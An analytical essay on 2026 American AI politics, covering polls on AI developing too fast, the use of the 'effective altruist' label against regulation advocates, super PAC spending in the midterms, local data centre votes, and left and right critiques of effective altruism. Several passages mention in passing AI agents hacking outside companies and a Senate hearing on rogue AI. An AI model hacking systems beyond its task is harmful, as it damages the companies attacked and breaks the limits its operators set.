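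About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The voters whom Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* gave ordinary reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks that could run day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president opposed regulation.

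In the *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which is different from wanting AI to slow down. A person can see that risk and still want AI to develop quickly, perhaps for the sake of medicine or to stay ahead of China, while someone who wants it to slow down may be thinking only of jobs. The overlap between the two groups could therefore be far from complete, even though the two results are very close.

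AP-NORC began interviewing ten days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax and eight days after the picture with the message that America would never be an effective altruist country. Most of Trump's own voters were not yet convinced that these fears were foolish. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of the public disapproved of how he was handling AI. The Democrats gained little from this. According to AP-NORC, 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

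The campaign may still have had an effect. To measure it, pollsters would have had to ask the same people the same question at the start of the month. Other news was pushing opinion the opposite way, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the hacking of outside companies by AI agents. Without the campaign, perhaps 60% of Republicans would have said "too fast". Or the attacks may have made some of them more worried, by telling them that people inside the industry were afraid.

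It is also hard to tell how much AI mattered to people when they voted. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Yet when The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters in mid-October to name the country's most important problem in their own words, the most common answers were inflation (22%), presidential leadership (14%) and the economy (12%). So few people mentioned AI that it did not get its own category.

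The two polls are compatible. Voters in the exit poll could call many things a major factor, and the question included data centres, which a lot of people blame for higher electricity bills. The October question allowed only one answer, and the pollsters may have counted fear of losing a job to AI as a concern about the economy. AI was probably one of several concerns for many voters and the main concern for very few.

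### The number of effective altruists among worried Americans

When a stranger says that AI is moving too fast, a sensible guess about whether they are an effective altruist starts from the base rate, the share of effective altruists among all the people who would say that.

If 64% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States think AI is developing too fast, that is about 173 million people. Singer, who has no reason to understate the movement's size, speaks of tens of thousands of effective altruists worldwide. Even if 50,000 of them lived in the United States and all thought AI was developing too fast, they would make up 0.03% of the worried adults, or about one in 3,500. Ten times as many would still be only 0.3%. Worry about AI is therefore almost no evidence that a person belongs to the movement.

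The share is far higher among organisations that lobby for AI laws. At least ten of the 44 supporters of SB 1047 in the spring of 2024, or 23%, had clear ties to effective altruism. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.03%, because it counts organisations with ties rather than people who are effective altruists, but no reasonable adjustment would close a nearly 800-fold gap.

Money explains most of the difference. Very few of the 173 million worried people will ever write to a legislator, let alone read a bill. Following legislation is a full-time job, and effective altruist donors were funding such jobs in AI safety years before most other funders took an interest. A venture capitalist or White House adviser who deals with AI bills mostly meets the people who hold those jobs. David Sacks could sincerely have believed that effective altruists were everywhere, because they were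 fairly common in the meetings that mattered to him.

He was wrong to apply that impression to the public. The share of supporters with clear ties to effective altruism also drops quickly as a coalition grows. By September 2024 only two of the sixteen main supporters of SB 1047 had such ties, and only two of the 141 organisations on Demand Progress's letter against the moratorium worked mainly on AI safety. It is reasonable to ask whether effective altruists fund an AI safety think tank, but there is no similar reason to suspect a nurses' union.

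The 173 million can't be counted as supporters of a particular bill either. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI, not about safety plans, incident reports or liability. Someone may think AI is moving too fast but distrust the government to slow it down, or care only about stopping a data centre near their home. About half of adults also thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and they did not have to choose between that and human control. When pollsters described SB 1047 to Californians, support ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the description.

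### Do attacks on a speaker's motives lower belief?

Psychologists have tested how people react when someone attacks the person behind a claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes, Johnston, MacKenzie and colleagues (2018) gave short scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 other adults. They paired each claim with criticism of the evidence, the scientist, or both. Some attacks on the scientist lowered belief in the claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did. Readers reacted about as strongly to a conflict of interest as to fraud.

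Information about funding affects experts too. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues, 2012) presented 269 American doctors with summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary named a company as the funder, even when the trial was well designed. In politics, *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that attack advertisements from unknown groups were more persuasive than the same attacks from a candidate, but that telling viewers who the groups' donors were removed the advantage.

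These results support part of what the label's users were doing. If voters learned that one donor had provided most of an AI safety group's budget, many would probably believe the group less. That reaction would sometimes be reasonable and sometimes excessive, as it was with the doctors and the well-designed trials.

The results carry over less well to the words "effective altruist". Everyone in the experiments understood the accusation, because a drug company's interest in selling drugs is obvious. Most Americans would not understand this one, and those who asked what it meant might hear about charitable work, such as providing malaria nets, rather than a reason for suspicion. The experiments also involved one speaker at a time, and an attack on the Center for AI Safety does not discredit a Republican governor or an actors' union that wants AI regulated for other reasons. Finally, people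 reading about an unfamiliar scientific claim have little besides the speaker to judge it by, whereas a truck driver who has seen a self-driving truck can worry about it without hearing from a think tank.

Two differences suggest that the label may have had a stronger effect than the attacks in these studies. Politicians repeat their attacks for months, while the participants read or watched an attack only once. Trump's supporters also trust him far more than a student trusts an anonymous critic in an experiment. The label could therefore have worked fairly well on a narrow audience, such as Republican officials who follow the president closely and know what the movement is. The memo was meant to persuade one person, Trump.

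### Who spent money on the elections

Sacks and others had warned of effective altruist money in politics, and in 2026 a good deal of money came from people with ties to the movement. Two networks of super PACs dominated the spending. Leading the Future opened in August 2025, and its main donors were Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna. Public First, which Anthropic supported, opened some months later to oppose it.

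Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI as a state legislator. The industry then grew more cautious. By late October, only 5% of its direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

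The most useful guide to the results is Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, from the Higher Ground Institute. The institute has Democratic ties through Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns. Gage therefore has some reason to be pleased with the results, but the spending figures come from federal records. Gage divides AI politics into six factions.

| Faction | Main concern | Money in the midterms | Result |
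|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Regulation protects big companies and helps China | $27.9 million, mainly from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races, won safe seats and one Florida district |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Part of $44.4 million, with Anthropic and its staff prominent | Its four named Democrats won, and one of its five named Republicans |
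| AI Populists | Who controls AI | The rest of the $44.4 million, from unions, technology workers and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech and data centres | None | Helped defeat data centres in local votes |
| AI Ethics | Harms AI does now | None | No candidates |
| Pragmatists | The wording of bills | None | No candidates |

Only the AI Safety faction has clear ties to effective altruism as a group, mostly through Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, though Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its donations on elections. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million. Dream NYC, an ally, got its money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street, the trading firm where Sam Bankman-Fried once worked. Some of those donors may well be effective altruists, but not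 everyone who works at these firms is.

People who use the label have a fair case based on the spending. The side that wanted more regulation outspent the side that wanted less by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and people with ties to effective altruism supplied much of the $44.4 million. A voter who saw a Public First advertisement could reasonably want to know that. But some of that money came from the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, which have no known ties to the movement, so calling all of it effective altruist money would repeat the mistake that Sacks made with the Doomer Industrial Complex.

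The sum can also be described in quite different ways. Sledge treats Public First and Leading the Future as two parts of one AI industry, because executives of AI companies funded both.

### Why the Democratic wave hides any effect of the label

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats on 3 November. Later that month, The Economist/YouGov asked Americans why the party had won control of Congress. Most vulnerable Republicans lose in a year like that, regardless of what people say about AI.

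This makes the AI Populists' record less impressive than it looks. Their two super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had eleven targets between them, and all eleven lost. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. A national wave moves races together, which makes that outcome more likely. The 80% is a guess, but political committees tend to pick opponents who are already in trouble. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

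The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost in an excellent year for Democrats, so the Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. The money may have contributed, although a single defeat can have many causes.

Party explains nearly all the other results. Apart from the candidates whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats, Gage names sixteen whom AI groups supported. All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. Which side of the AI debate had backed the Republicans made little difference. All six whom pro-industry groups supported lost, including Senator Susan Collins of Maine, as did four of the five whom the safety network supported, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won.

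Party explains fifteen of the sixteen results, which leaves almost nothing for the label to explain. Calling AI regulation an effective altruist project might have lost Republicans a few votes, gained them a few, or had no effect. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing similar districts where candidates did and did not use the label, or by polling voters about it. Effective altruism was not a main issue in any known race, as one would expect when so few voters had heard of it.

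Scott Wiener's election is the result most relevant to the label's history. In 2024 Dean Ball wrote that Wiener's position on AI was the same as effective altruism's, and in November 2026 Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. The label evidently did not ruin him, but he ran in San Francisco, where Democrats win easily, so his victory is weak evidence that the label would be harmless elsewhere. Public First's help gives him a closer link to money from people with ties to the movement than he had when he wrote SB 1047. However, a super PAC cannot legally give money to a candidate, and support that came two years after the bill cannot explain why he introduced it.

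Local votes on data centres are easier to separate from the wave, because voters were judging a building project instead of a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Almost 20 of these were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". The Tech Right's network had spent at least $3.2 million to support the Republican.

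These votes are strong evidence that people dislike data centres, but not that they support AI safety laws, since residents can object to noise, water use and electricity prices without having any view on whether AI will escape human control. The votes also make it harder to believe that opposition to the industry depends on effective altruist donors, who have mostly funded work on other things.

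### Conservatives who kept asking for regulation

Republican senator Josh Hawley pushed for AI regulation after September, which suggests that the label had not made it toxic on the right. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI about two weeks after the Pentagon's posts, he called for making companies liable for the harm their models cause. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarises a *Politico* report, describes this as a direct contrast to Trump's preference for letting companies follow voluntary standards.

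Democrats praised Hawley at the hearing. Some had stopped working with him on technology after he voted against certifying the 2020 election, and *Politico* saw the friendly atmosphere as the latest sign that those alliances had recovered. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, thought politicians who took up the issue would probably "reach beyond their base".

Other Republicans stayed closer to the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a voluntary framework, while John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that some "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary. The label may have discouraged less prominent Republicans from going as far as Hawley, who had long been known for attacking technology companies. This is hard to confirm, because politicians who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill leave no record of the decision. But Johnson and Thune had an obvious reason to stay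 close to Trump that was unrelated to effective altruism, and Thune was still willing to accept some regulation.

The division on the right also predated the campaign. On 9 September, five days before Trump's "hoax" remark, Joe Allen of Humans First debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, in front of what Smith (2026) calls a hard-right crowd. Smith treats Allen's side as the winner in the headline, *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Allen described a data centre as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was referring to the recent hacks by AI agents, which people in AI safety were also citing. But the comparison was aimed at people who want less immigration, and an effective altruist would be unlikely to choose it.

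The label may have worked once among conservatives. Suspicion about the origins of Humans First probably helped turn people close to the administration against the group. But no prominent conservative is known to have left it, and it continued to publish proposals in October.

### Supporters of regulation who attack effective altruism

Some of the harshest criticism of effective altruism that autumn came from people who want tighter control of AI companies. Émile Torres published a 7,200-word attack on the movement two days after the Pentagon's picture appeared. Torres recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". So even some academics who study threats to humanity's survival disliked the movement years before American politicians noticed it.

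On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of claiming to care about distant strangers while giving more and more of their money to each other. It cites Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement that had recently hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who was convicted of fraud.

The accusation is partly right. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and much of that must have gone on salaries in a field where effective altruists are common. But it also set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and that money goes to things like malaria medicine for children with no connection to the movement. Paying people who share the donor's views is normal for any cause that needs specialists, but it becomes a problem when nobody outside the group checks whether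 the work is good.

The criticism in the magazine *AI Frontiers* comes from closer to the AI safety movement, because the Center for AI Safety supports the magazine. Williams complains there partly that effective altruists would hand the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. In another article there, *Suicidal Compassion*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, makes a related charge against utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. He warns that utilitarians working at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines.

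Hendrycks's charge resembles the memo's line about putting "possible machine minds over Americans", but he reaches the opposite conclusion about policy. The memo's author wanted Trump to dismiss the warnings about AI, whereas Hendrycks thinks the danger is real and that some of the people building AI make it worse. Opponents of regulation have often used his organisation as their main example of an effective altruist front, but he is now publicly attacking a philosophy that many effective altruists hold.

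The Center may be distancing itself from effective altruism partly because the name has become a liability. If so, the label has changed how at least one of its targets behaves. But Hendrycks has not softened his view of the danger, and a front for effective altruists would be unlikely to tell the public that their moral philosophy could end the human race.

The attacks from both directions have not visibly split the groups that want AI regulated, though their own disagreements might. Guardrails Alliance, which the teachers' union helps fund, says it aims to "make AI money politically toxic". It and Public First both support regulation, and both celebrated in November. But taken literally, Guardrails Alliance's aim would make Anthropic's $40 million as unwelcome as Andreessen's $25 million, whatever Anthropic's staff believe about effective altruism.
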